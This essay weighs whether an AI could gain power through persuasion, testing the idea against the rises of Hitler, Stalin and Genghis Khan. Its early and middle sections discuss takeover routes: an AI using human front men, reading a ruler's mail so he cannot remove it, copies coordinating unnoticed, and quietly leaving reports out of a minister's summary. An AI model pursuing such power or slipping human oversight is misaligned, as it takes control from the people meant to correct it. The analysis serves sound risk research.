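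If people will only follow somebody with a body, an AI could recruit a human front man. Fodor thought this would be highly dangerous for the AI. The followers would be loyal to the front man, so the AI would depend on him for everything. If a proxy at the top of the seven-tier pyramid stopped listening to the AI, the AI would lose all 11.1 million people. In his 2020 review, Fodor considered whether the AI could play several proxies off against each other, as Hitler did with his subordinates. He answered that such an arrangement usually lasts only where subordinates feel some trust and loyalty towards the ruler, and that the ruler must keep watching for plots.

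Kokotajlo replied that history has many examples of people who ruled from behind the throne, often with no official title, because those who held the titles were loyal to them. He granted that sometimes the titled people rebel and the hidden ruler loses everything. Deng Xiaoping kept his power without a title. He gave up his last government post in 1990, and two years later he turned China back towards market reforms by touring its southern cities and talking to officials. But unlike an AI, Deng had fought alongside many of the men who ran the party and the army, and they had known him for half a century.

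Using several proxies would protect an AI against a single betrayal but make it more likely to be betrayed by someone. Suppose each proxy has a one in ten chance of breaking away in any year, independently of the others. A single proxy is still loyal after ten years with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. With five, the chance that at least one is still loyal is 88 per cent, but the chance that all five are is about half of one per cent. The AI would therefore almost certainly have at least one enemy who knew what it was and could tell everyone.

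Kokotajlo also doubted that the AI would have to hide. He wrote that a charismatic enough AI could openly lead a group of people like Lemoine, and he asked whether the characters in the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, had really seemed so implausible. People do become attached to chatbots, and such a group would partly solve Fodor's problem, because a proxy whose own staff were devoted to the AI could not break away without losing them.

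The proxy's temptation to turn on the AI also grows as he rises. At first he needs its money and advice. Once he commands an army, he needs them much less, and his hidden partner is now a danger to him because it knows how he got there. So the AI, like the general, has reason to worry about what its ally will do after they have won. Human advisers in that position often ended up in prison or dead. An AI that handled the new ruler's messages and read his officers' mail would be harder to get rid of, because he would have to plan its removal without using those channels.

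## The case that rulers took over existing organisations

Some critics deny the third step of the argument from rulers, that words won these men their power. They think a ruler's words worked because an organisation already existed whose members were ready to act on them, and that an outsider who used the same words would have achieved very little. Similarly, a front man could become dangerous to the AI behind him by commanding an army that neither of them created.

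Ord wrote of the three rulers "scaling up from the power of an individual". Fodor replied in his 2020 review that they had captured existing power structures: the Mongol tribes, the Soviet government and the German government. He allowed that Genghis came closest to building something himself, since he founded a unified Mongol state. Fodor also argued from Ord's own book, which credits humanity's success to creativity and cooperation as well as intelligence. He noted that people today seem to be no cleverer than people were 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they cooperate on a larger scale and build on what earlier generations learned.

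If a man takes over a country of 60 million people and then conquers his neighbours until he rules 240 million, Ord would say that his power has grown 240-million-fold. Fodor would credit him with little more than the fourfold growth after he took over. Both counts are reasonable. An AI would also exist in a world full of governments and companies, so it matters how much one person has managed to take over. But that depends on the opportunity as well as the person, and Fodor says that the three still had to convince enough people to follow them. Under his objection, words therefore still played some part in their rise, and only the history of each career can show how large a part.

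### Stalin as the most intelligent person ever

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) by examining his own definition of intelligence. He had told someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

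He could have narrowed the definition to skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people don't excel at that, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with it even less than with height. He thinks power comes from the authority and trust that lead many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, the players start with nearly equal forces, and none of them starts with a president's authority.

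The conclusion about Stalin doesn't quite follow from Patel's definition, which is about ability across many domains. If power depends on both skill and circumstances, as in the lower-bound argument, Stalin's career shows only how one man did in one set of circumstances. His general ability to achieve goals would be more like an average over many circumstances, and nobody knows how he would have done as a shopkeeper, a shipwrecked sailor or the leader of a small party in Sweden. So the definition still holds, but we can't tell how intelligent a ruler was from the power he reached, which leaves Patel's main point intact.

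An AI's power also depends on its circumstances. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the science and technology blog Nintil, gives the example of an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. It might do little better in 17th-century London. The same AI would be dangerous in a society where anyone can rent computers almost anonymously and people deal with one another through screens, because it could pass for a human.

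### Office, organisation and skill

The claim that rulers took over existing organisations runs together three ideas, and they have different consequences for an AI.

One explanation is that authority belongs to the office. When a new president takes over, the generals who obeyed the old one obey him the next morning, even if he is less able and they voted against him. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* calls this "keyholder" power. A rich man is powerful because banks and companies respond to his passwords, signature and identity papers. If the rulers had this kind of power, an AI would need keys more than eloquence. Some keys, such as passwords, work for anybody who has them. An AI that stole a president's password could send messages from his account, but it would not have his right to command, so it would have to keep pretending to be him.

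Authority of this kind can also stop at the edge of the organisation. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* gives the example of Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submitting, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. Wentworth distinguishes this dominance from bargaining power, which mostly means money. Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom had plenty of bargaining power after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but it had only 13 employees, so he commanded hardly anybody. Ord's AI, with its stolen bank accounts, would start out much more like Systrom than like Zhu Di.

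The claim may instead be that the organisation supplies the force, whoever leads it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, Katja Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. She concludes that we shouldn't expect something a little smarter than one person to make better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. Patel makes a similar point about Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. If organisations made the rulers powerful, the size of a ruler's conquests is evidence of the strength of his army and his country's factories, and much less of his own abilities.

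Or perhaps rulers need rare gifts that we wouldn't normally call intelligence. The best figures are about company bosses. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, compared nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies with other men, using measurements from when they were 18. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5 per cent when the researchers combined this with height and noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as emotional stability. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability. Even so, for every head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of traits than the median head and never got such a job.

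Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016) found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* that Swedish municipal politicians, too, were on average significantly smarter than the population, and better leaders. So intelligence helps people rise, though Grace thinks only modestly. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and she notes that the high-IQ society Mensa "isn't a major force in the world".

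The shortage of geniuses in high office is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A country of 60 million has 60 people who are one-in-a-million clever. Suppose each is a thousand times as likely as the average citizen to become the next president. Each then has a 1 in 60,000 chance, and the chance that any of the 60 gets the job is 1 in 1,000. Intelligence could help enormously and the president would still almost always be somebody else. Patel is right that physicists don't run the world, but great physicists are so rare that we would hardly expect one to.

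### What the replies concede

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answer the point about skill as Yudkowsky did in 2007, by counting charisma as part of intelligence. On *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a web page that accompanies their book about AI risk, they agree that nerds don't run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean everything that separates human brains from those of mice. An AI that had all of this would also have the rulers' talents.

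Under this definition, a machine's brilliance at physics no longer shows that it is intelligent in the required sense. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But AIs are getting smarter by training on valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these has little to do with power. Intelligence in this sense also isn't enough to make someone president, because other people have to recognise him as president.

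An obvious answer to Fodor is that if the rulers captured organisations, an AI might capture one too. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* takes its title from the computer security term for gaining access that nobody meant you to have, and treats intelligence as the ability to do this in society at large. Zhu Di, one of many historical examples, gained an emperor's authority by taking the throne from his nephew, but he was already a prince with an army. An AI would also need a starting position, and people would have a say in what it was.

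Grace argues that what people can get out of a society depends on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or make them president, and that people may refuse to do any of this for an AI. If an AI does get work, its wages will probably go to its owners. People may also hesitate to trust it with important jobs, because they cannot check what it wants. Grace describes a possible future in which AIs can't vote or hold property but are very persuasive speakers. The danger in that future is that people will willingly hand them power, moved by their claims to be an oppressed minority.

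In that future, eloquence matters as a way of getting a place in human society. Someone who argues that an AI could capture an organisation, or that people might give it a place in one, has therefore given up Ord's picture of a rise from almost nothing. The AI would start from whatever position people had let it take, and how much further it had to rise would depend on them.

Others reply that the link between intelligence and power might be weak among humans because humans are so alike, and much stronger for a mind far beyond them. Grace doubts that humans are so alike. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst. She found guesses of 400 to 2,800 points for the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, so they took about forty years to cross the human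 range. This is good evidence that people differ a lot at chess, but it only compares the human range with what lies below it, and the reply is about how much power a mind far above that range could gain.

*Intelligence as privilege escalation* is ambivalent about this. It suggests that a superintelligence may be able to make sudden leaps in power, perhaps by inventing new technology, but that probably no individual has made a comparable leap since humans began to allocate resources by rights and roles. World leaders know how much power depends on the position someone holds, so they may underrate what a vastly better mind could do. The self-taught outsiders who worry most about AI may overrate it.

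Hitler and Stalin were within the human range of skill, so anyone who replies by appealing to minds far outside that range needs other evidence. If differences in skill explain little about which humans rule, then circumstances explain most of it, and the rulers are poor evidence of what skill can do.

The most direct reply to Grace's hundred thousand workers is that many copies of an AI would already be an organisation. Lucas Klein, in a comment on Patel's essay, wrote that a single AI is a collective because it can copy itself and share its memories. Another reader, commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay, argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue common goals in ways people would struggle to prevent or even notice. Grace thinks the total amount of mental work matters. She thinks that AIs that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann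 probably couldn't take over the world, but that they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations.

Such an organisation might not need a ruler. In the comments on his essay, Wentworth argues that hierarchies work badly at large scale because everything has to wait for the attention of the person at the top, so he expects very capable AIs to coordinate in other ways. One commenter disagreed, arguing that defence, law and taxes all rest on dominance and will continue to.

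Grace also gives big corporations as a counterexample. They already have their own goals and abilities far beyond any individual's, and people have mostly managed to live with them. Anyone who expects copies of an AI to behave differently has to explain why. One reason might be that the people in a corporation quarrel, resign and talk to journalists, while copies with the same goals might not.

The copies could design a weapon, but they would still need people or machines to build and fire it. They would also run on computers that somebody else owned, unless they had stolen or bought their own. Hitler's example would be little evidence that an AI could win this way, because he had to recruit people who had purposes of their own.

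### Why position matters more than eloquence

If authority and organisation do most of the work, an AI's power will depend less on how well it talks than on whose instructions people follow. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that power grows roughly in proportion to the power you already have. Suppose that a government's power grows by 10 per cent a year, while a cleverer AI's grows by 20 per cent. After *t* years, an AI that starts with a fraction *r* of the government's power has this share of it:

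*r* × (1.2 / 1.1)*ᵗ*

If it starts with a thousandth of the government's power, it needs 79 years to catch up. If somebody gives it a position worth a tenth, it needs 26 years. Staying outside and raising its growth rate to 30 per cent would help less, since it would still need 41 years.

Skill can still overcome a weak starting position. An AI that began with a thousandth of the government's power and doubled its power every year would catch up in less than twelve years. Grace knows of no reason to expect greater intelligence to eventually overcome every other advantage. In this calculation it always does if it makes power grow faster, but only because the government does nothing to stop the AI for decades. A real government would be more likely to interfere, and it would find an outsider easier to shut down than a system its own ministries relied on.

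Position also changes how people take the same words. Soldiers ignore a stranger who tells them to move to another town, but they will obey the same order from the army's own scheduling system. An AI that ran this system, approved payments or summarised reports for a minister could have great influence without writing persuasively. If it left a report out of the minister's summary, he would still make the decision himself, but with less information. Tests of how persuasive an AI is would miss this influence. To find it, you would have to ask which of the AI's instructions people carry out without checking, and who would notice if some were wrong.

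Patel thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, without a coup or a single AI that outwits the world. Without any speech or rally, managers might then give AIs authority over one task at a time because the AIs did the work more cheaply. Grace's point about trust implies that this would happen more slowly wherever a mistake or betrayal would do serious harm, but a firm whose rivals had already automated would be under pressure to take the risk. Managers could in principle take the authority back, but that gets harder once they have let go the people who knew how to do the work.

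## What brought Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan to power

Stalin gained authority much as an AI might in those firms, by taking on dull tasks, one at a time, from colleagues who were glad to be rid of them. Hitler's rise looks quite different. He started with no position and became famous for his speeches, and Alexander chose him as the example of what a persuader can do. Of the three men, he is the one we would most expect to have won power through words.

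### Hitler as a speaker

At thirty, Hitler was a private first class with no profession and no money, but the German army found that he could speak well. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler*, the army's information office in Munich recruited him in May 1919 to help protect the troops from Communist ideas. After a short course, the army paid him to lecture at a camp near Augsburg to soldiers who couldn't leave.

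In September 1919, Hitler's intelligence work took him to a meeting of the German Workers' Party, a tiny nationalist group. He stood up to denounce a speaker who wanted Bavaria to break away, and within a month he had joined. His membership number was 555, but the party had started counting at 501 to look bigger. In July 1921 he resigned and demanded dictatorial powers as a condition of coming back. The committee, which couldn't fill a large hall without him, agreed. By November 1923 the party, now called the National Socialist German Workers' Party, had 55,000 members, about a thousand times as many as when he joined.

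Hitler's early rise supports the argument from rulers better than any other part of the three careers. He had no office or wealth, and almost everyone who joined his party did so by choice. But he had help. Ernst Röhm, a former army captain, and Hermann Göring, a famous fighter pilot, brought in military contacts, and Röhm organised the party's storm troopers, the SA, who numbered 4,000 to 5,000 by the spring of 1923. That year, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and the currency collapsed.

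Hitler then tried to use his following to take over the government. On the night of 8 November 1923 he and his men broke into a rally in a Munich beer hall and took hostage the head of the Bavarian government, the local army commander and the chief of the state police. They were the right men to persuade because they commanded troops, and they promised to join his march on Berlin, but they went back on their word as soon as he let them go. The next day he marched through Munich at the head of about 2,000 men, and the police opened fire and ended the coup.

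At his trial for treason, Hitler presented himself as a patriot, which impressed the judges and made him known all over Germany. They gave him the lowest sentence the law allowed, five years, and he served nine months. His performance was remarkable, but the judges had sympathies he could appeal to, and a Communist who spoke as well would probably have served longer.

### What his campaign speeches did to the vote

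Soon after Hitler's release from prison, Bavaria and most other German states banned him from speaking in public, and attendance at Nazi meetings fell. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and over the next six years he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. In the same period his party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 per cent to more than 37 per cent. The timing alone does not show that the speeches won the votes.

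The political scientists Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this on about 1,000 German counties and cities. They counted a place as visited if its centre lay within ten kilometres of a venue. Simply comparing visited and unvisited places would mislead because Hitler chose where to speak and favoured, for example, populous places, where the Nazis tended to do worse. For each election, Selb and Munzert estimated every county's chance of a visit from its number of voters, its distance from an airfield, the closeness of the last result, the strength of the local party, earlier visits and the speeches of Joseph Goebbels, the second most important Nazi speaker. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had almost the same chance, leaving out neighbours whose residents might have travelled to hear him. Then they compared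 how the vote had changed in each pair. If the Nazi vote rose from 3 to 18 per cent in both counties, the estimated effect of the speech would be zero.

Most of their estimates lie within one percentage point of zero, as a share of all eligible voters, and hardly any differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was slightly negative. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no systematic difference.

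The one clear success for Hitler's speeches came in the second round of the 1932 presidential election. President Paul von Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself. Hitler hired a plane and spoke in 21 places, up to five in one day. He gained more than two million votes over the first round, and Selb and Munzert think his appearances produced some of that gain, but he still lost by 53 per cent to 37. So his speeches worked best when he faced little opposing campaigning and the campaign was too short for their effect to fade.

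This method can only detect what a speech did near the place where Hitler gave it. If newspapers carried his words across the country and moved the vote everywhere, comparing counties would miss the effect. Selb and Munzert think this effect was small, because the Nazis had no access to radio, their national newspaper had few readers and most of the press was hostile. But hostile coverage can also make a politician famous, and comparing counties cannot show how many votes the party would have won under a duller leader.

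Even so, most Nazi voters can't have heard him in person. The party won about 13.7 million votes in July 1932. If the 4.5 million attendances had all been different people who voted for him, they would have made up only about a third of that total. His visits to towns also made little difference to how people there voted. This weakens both the picture of Hitler as a hypnotist and the objection that a leader needs to be physically present.

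Most voters who heard a Nazi speaker heard someone other than Hitler. Between 1928 and 1933, according to *Mail-order Demagogues*, a history of the Nazi school for speakers, a party official named Fritz Reinhardt trained 6,000 speakers by post. Training a speaker cost less than printing a poster, and more voters heard Reinhardt's promises than those of any other Nazi, including Hitler. If each of his speakers had addressed only 50 people a month, they would have reached 3.6 million listeners a year, while Hitler reached 4.5 million in six years. Words did spread the Nazi message, but thousands of ordinary speakers delivered them, using material mailed to them.

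Hitler's speeches may have built the party even if they changed few votes, by bringing in money and members and making the party look energetic. Selb and Munzert don't rule this out. They found that the local party grew no faster over a whole parliamentary term in places he had visited, but their membership samples were too small to detect a brief surge after a speech. The idea is most convincing for the years before 1923, when he spoke repeatedly in one city and the party had little else to offer.

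### Members, marches and radio

From the mid-1920s, Nazis recruited heavily among people they already knew. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), the economists Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth counted the clubs in 229 German towns, from choirs and gymnasts to rabbit breeders, and compared the counts with party membership records. In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined the party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 in the other towns. Existing members also brought in more newcomers where there were more clubs.

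Nazi sympathies might have produced the clubs instead of the other way round. To check, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of clubs each town had in the 1860s, many of them left over from the liberal revolution of 1848, and still found the link. The link was absent in the German states with more stable governments. The researchers think clubs helped by spreading the party's message and making people trust those who brought it. This was also persuasion by words, but it depended on the speaker being a neighbour or a fellow singer, so Hitler couldn't have done it himself, however well he spoke.

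Some propaganda contained hardly any argument. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) used police records to trace the routes of Nazi marches through Hamburg in 1932, and followed the vote in 622 precincts over six elections. The Nazi vote share rose by almost two percentage points more along the route than in the least exposed areas. Some districts turned against the Nazis after the marches. Districts that no march had passed through also swung towards the Nazis if they had close social ties to places on the route. The researchers inferred these ties from how influenza had spread through the city in 1918, and attributed up to half of the marches' total effect to them.

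Caprettini and colleagues present this as a contrast to Selb and Munzert's result, but both may be right. A march can win over one street and repel another, leaving the average for the whole county almost unchanged. People who watch a march learn little about the marchers' programme, but they see how many others have already joined. Singh's coup plotters similarly wanted their fellow officers to believe that many others had already joined them.

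Radio allows a better test of words alone, because the same radio sets carried opposite messages within a few years. Until 1929 German stations broadcast almost no politics. Then the government added political news that favoured itself, and gave the Nazis and the Communists no airtime. Hitler controlled the stations after he became chancellor in January 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, predicted signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without reception.

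Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio helped them. They won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 without radio. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of what the party had gained since November. It is also more than the margin by which the Nazis and their nationalist coalition partner won a joint majority, although the partner might have picked up some of the lost votes.

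Once the dictatorship was in place, radio propaganda encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities, except in places with little history of antisemitism, where it had the opposite effect. Adena and colleagues judged that history partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death. They take this reversal as a sign that the broadcasts changed minds in both directions. If listeners had only learned from the broadcasts what the regime would let them get away with, nobody would have become less willing to denounce a neighbour.

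Radio broadcasts moved votes by a few points in whichever direction the people who controlled the transmitters wanted. Hitler got control of the transmitters by becoming chancellor. In the four months before the election of March 1933 he made only 36 public appearances, compared with 243 in the campaigns of 1932, yet his party had its best result. By then he also controlled the police, who were arresting Communists.

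### Street violence and the appointment

The SA supplied the Nazi party's physical force long before the party controlled any police. In a dispatch of 9 August 1932, which Virginia Tech has put online, the American ambassador told Washington that Nazis had committed "acts of atrocious violence" every day since the July election, from East Prussia to Bavaria. Eleven people died in clashes at the end of that election campaign, according to a newspaper report in German History in Documents and Images' *A Bloody Conclusion to the Election Campaign*. Communists and defenders of the republic fought as well. The government had banned the SA in April 1932, but the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat who wanted Hitler's cooperation, lifted the ban two months later.

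Violence affected voting too. Hitler's visits before the 1930 election lowered turnout by about 2.4 percentage points, mostly at the Communists' expense, which Selb and Munzert connect with Nazi attacks on opponents. Violence also gave Hitler bargaining power. Satyanath and colleagues cite a 1932 war game from which the army, limited to 100,000 men by the peace treaty of 1919, concluded that the SA had a good chance of beating it in a civil war.

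None of this made Hitler chancellor. In November 1932 the Nazi vote fell to 33 per cent, and in December Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, resigned his offices. In the historian Henry Turner's view, the party was close to collapse until 4 January 1933, when Hitler met Papen, the former chancellor, who wanted to return to power. Papen's successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, had hoped to tame the Nazis by giving them a share in government without the chancellorship, but Papen negotiated behind Schleicher's back. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Papen persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler so that he could be vice-chancellor himself, and the conservatives around Papen thought they could use Hitler as a "tool". History Today's *Adolf Hitler becomes German Chancellor* explains that they saw him as a demagogue with no experience of government, whose party would bring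 them the support they needed in parliament.

Historians have argued for decades about whether something like Hitler's rise was bound to happen. Beck and Jones review the debate in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective* and conclude that it was not. George Mosse believed that German nationalism was so strong that Hitler, or someone like him, would probably have come to power even without the Depression. Others hold a few men around the aging President Hindenburg responsible. Hitler's oratory explains little of his appointment on either view. Mosse's view implies that another nationalist could have taken his place. On the other view, Hitler had to win over Papen in private, and he offered him the votes of millions of people and a promise of cooperation.

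Beck and Jones also stress that the seizure of power took much longer than a day. At the end of February, after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended most civil liberties. In March parliament let Hitler's government make laws without its approval. Ludwig Kaas, the leader of the Catholic Centre Party, helped persuade his colleagues to vote for this, partly out of fear of Nazi violence. By the summer every other party was gone. In June 1934 Hitler had Röhm and other SA leaders killed, along with conservatives who had plotted against him. The Bavarian police had fired on Hitler ten years earlier, but by 1934 the army and the civil service were carrying out his orders because he was the head of the government.

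### Stalin's appointments

Stalin was not a gifted speaker like Hitler. He spoke Russian with a strong Georgian accent and usually in a monotone. In 1922 the best orator among the Bolsheviks, the party that had taken power in Russia in 1917, was Leon Trotsky, who had also built the Red Army. If oratory or military fame had decided who would succeed Lenin, Trotsky would have won. Instead the party expelled him in 1927, and Stalin had him deported from the Soviet Union two years later.

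Stalin also started from a position of power. By 1922 he belonged to the Politburo, the small committee that ran a party of roughly half a million people, which in turn ran the state. That April, *Pravda* printed a short notice of his appointment as General Secretary, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reproduces in *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*. The party had created the post to tidy up its administration, supervise its staff and see that people carried out decisions. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum writes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat wasn't especially prestigious at the time, and that Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance and rhetorical skill people expected of the party's leader.

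As General Secretary, Stalin had a large say in who got which job. Boris Souvarine, a French Communist who broke with Moscow and became one of Stalin's first biographers, described how Stalin moved officials around one by one, for reasons known only to himself. Local secretaries influenced the choice of delegates to the party congress, the congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee confirmed the General Secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power.

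A small calculation shows how quickly such a circle could work. Suppose that 40 per cent of local secretaries support Stalin at the start, that he replaces 15 per cent of them every year, and that 80 per cent of the people he picks support him. After *t* years his support is

0.8 − 0.4 × 0.85*ᵗ*

He has a majority after two years and 62 per cent after five, without having changed a single person's mind.

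The calculation assumes that people stay loyal to whoever appointed them, which is doubtful, since Stalin can't have known most of the people he appointed. Harris (2009) writes in *Stalin as General Secretary* that the sources of Stalin's power are "much described and little studied". Local secretaries may have backed him out of self-interest rather than gratitude. Rivals in their own regions were calling for freer debate and real elections, and Stalin was useful to the secretaries because he disliked both.

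In notes he dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, when he was very ill, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous authority and suggested that the party move him to another post. No Bolshevik's words carried more weight than Lenin's. But when party leaders heard the notes in May 1924, four months after his death, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin because they were more afraid of Trotsky, and the Central Committee agreed. Lenin's advice failed because the people who had to act on it had other aims. Zinoviev and Kamenev broke with Stalin the following year and soon found that many of the party congress delegates were loyal to him.

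### Governing from the Black Sea

Once Stalin was in control, his rule came closer than anything else in the three careers to what an AI without a body might do. From 1931 to 1936, according to *The Stalin-Kaganovich Correspondence, 1931-36*, he spent two to three months of every year at his house on the Black Sea, about 1,400 kilometres from Moscow. He kept watch over the Politburo and gave it orders through letters and coded telegrams to Lazar Kaganovich, his most trusted deputy. The book (Davies et al., 2003) contains translations of 177 of these documents, 52 of them from 1936.

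Stalin had worked the same way earlier with Vyacheslav Molotov, his closest associate. In the summer of 1930, silver coins were disappearing from circulation because people were hoarding them. In a letter printed in *Stalin's Letters to Molotov, 1925-1936* (1995), Stalin told Molotov to purge the finance ministry and the State Bank and "definitely shoot two or three dozen wreckers", ordinary cashiers among them. He also complained about the heads of both institutions, who lost their posts that autumn. In other letters, he directed the campaign against his rivals and pressed for peasants to give up their land to collective farms.

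In July 1932, with famine approaching, Stalin wrote from the south to propose that anyone who stole from a collective farm should face death or at least ten years in prison. The government issued the law on 7 August, less than three weeks later, and within about half a year courts had convicted some 100,000 people under it. In August 1936 he was in the south again while a Moscow court tried Zinoviev and Kamenev and sentenced them to death. A month later he and a colleague telegraphed the Politburo that Nikolai Yezhov must take over the secret police at once. Yezhov was appointed the next day and ran the secret police through the worst years of the terror.

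The style of these texts persuaded nobody. Harold Shukman's review of the letters to Molotov, *Russia's poisonous penpals*, describes Stalin as "angry, vindictive and misanthropic". Molotov had worked beside Stalin in the Secretariat since 1922, and Kaganovich had run its department for assigning officials. Both men owed Stalin their careers and agreed with most of his aims. Later they also had reason to fear him. In 1937 and 1938 he had Molotov's assistants arrested.

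Stalin's correspondence is strong evidence that one person can run a huge state through short written messages for months at a time, but weak evidence that messages could have brought him to power, since the people who read them obeyed because of what he had done in Moscow during the previous ten years. The terror that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. Stalin ordered much of it by signing lists of names, but the police who made the arrests belonged to an organisation that Lenin's government had founded in 1917.

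### Genghis Khan's followers

Historians know far less about Genghis Khan's rise than about Hitler's or Stalin's. The *Secret History* is the only long account by Mongols who lived close to his time. Nobody knows who wrote it, and scholars disagree on whether it dates from 1228, 1240 or later. Officials who worked for his descendants wrote the main Persian histories. Modern historians have argued for birth dates from 1155 to 1167, and the *Secret History* has almost nothing on the ten or so years after a serious defeat early in his career. Paul Ratchnevsky, one of his biographers, suspected that he spent part of that time as a captive in northern China. The conversations in the *Secret History* are probably invented, at least in their wording, but they show what Mongols thought a leader ought to say.

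According to the chronicler, Genghis, then named Temüjin, was about nine when enemies poisoned his father, a minor chief. The father's followers left. Temüjin's mother rode after them carrying her husband's standard and brought some back, but they soon left again. Temüjin had a claim by birth, but followers would not stay without someone who could protect them and lead raids.

Temüjin gained his first followers one at a time. A boy named Bo'orchu, whom he met on the road, helped him recover some stolen horses, refused to take any as a reward, and stayed with him for life. Temüjin also found a powerful patron in Toghrul, the ruler of a much larger people and a sworn brother of his dead father. When Temüjin married, he gave Toghrul a black sable coat, the best thing his wife had brought with her. When raiders then carried off his wife, Toghrul and Temüjin's friend Jamukha raised an army and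 got her back. The chronicler's figure of 40,000 men is surely a great exaggeration, but almost all of the soldiers served other leaders.

On the steppe, words mattered mostly as promises. A man named Qorchi came over from Jamukha with a vision in which Heaven had chosen Temüjin to rule, and asked what he would get for the news. Temüjin promised him command of ten thousand men, and Qorchi asked for thirty beautiful wives as well. In 1206, after he had won, Temüjin gave Qorchi both. His followers could trust such promises because they had seen him meet smaller obligations for twenty years.

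Temüjin's followers had also seen him fight. In a battle in about 1201 an arrow hit him in the neck. One of them, Jelme, sucked blood from the wound until after midnight, then crept half-naked into the enemy camp to find him something to drink. After the battle a captured archer admitted that he had shot and killed one of Temüjin's horses. Temüjin praised his honesty, took him into his service and renamed him Jebe, after a kind of arrow. Jebe later led armies as far as the Caucasus. An AI could also recruit a talented enemy, but that enemy would not be joining someone he had nearly killed.

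Temüjin's equals broke their promises to him more often. Some of his high-born relatives had helped to make him khan and sworn to serve him. In 1202 he ordered his troops not to stop for plunder until they had beaten the Tatars. When these relatives plundered anyway, he took their loot, and they deserted to Toghrul. The next year Toghrul turned on him too. Temüjin escaped with 2,600 men by the chronicler's count, and sent riders to recite long reproaches from memory to Toghrul, Jamukha and his relatives. The chronicler says Toghrul was sorry, but his son wanted war. The messages may have gained Temüjin some time, but he needed an army to defeat Toghrul. Some months later he surprised Toghrul's camp during a feast and destroyed his power in three days of fighting.

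Genghis Khan was brutal to many of those he defeated. After beating the Tatars, the chronicler says, his men killed every male taller than the linchpin of a cart. By the time he had the wrestler Büri Bökö killed, other chiefs had good reason to think resistance was more dangerous than submission.

At a great assembly in 1206, Temüjin took the title Genghis Khan and divided his people into 95 units, each meant to supply a thousand soldiers and subdivided into hundreds and tens. He gave some commands to men of humble birth, including a carpenter and a shepherd. Many units mixed people from different tribes, so a chief could no longer leave and take his own people with him, the way followers of Temüjin's father had once left. He also took commanders' sons into a personal guard of ten thousand, where they trained as officers and served as hostages.

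Such an army needs few steps between the ruler and the rider. An order passed from the khan to a commander of a thousand, then of a hundred, then of ten, and then to the rider. If nine in ten obey at each step, about 66 per cent of the riders act on the order, compared with 48 per cent in a chain of seven steps. The Mongols also made sure that more than nine in ten obeyed. Giovanni da Pian del Carpine, a friar who visited them in the 1240s, reported that if a few men of a ten ran away in battle, the Mongols put all ten to death. Such a rule gives each man a strong reason to stop the others from running.

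Genghis Khan probably never learned to read, so messengers carried his orders. He did have his sons taught to write, in a script he adopted from the Uighurs, a Turkic people. The network of relay stations, set a day's journey or less apart so that riders could change horses, came mostly later, and the chronicler credits it to his son Ögedei. But Genghis already relied on generals he didn't see for years at a time, and in 1217 he left the war in northern China to one of them, Muqali, while he turned west.

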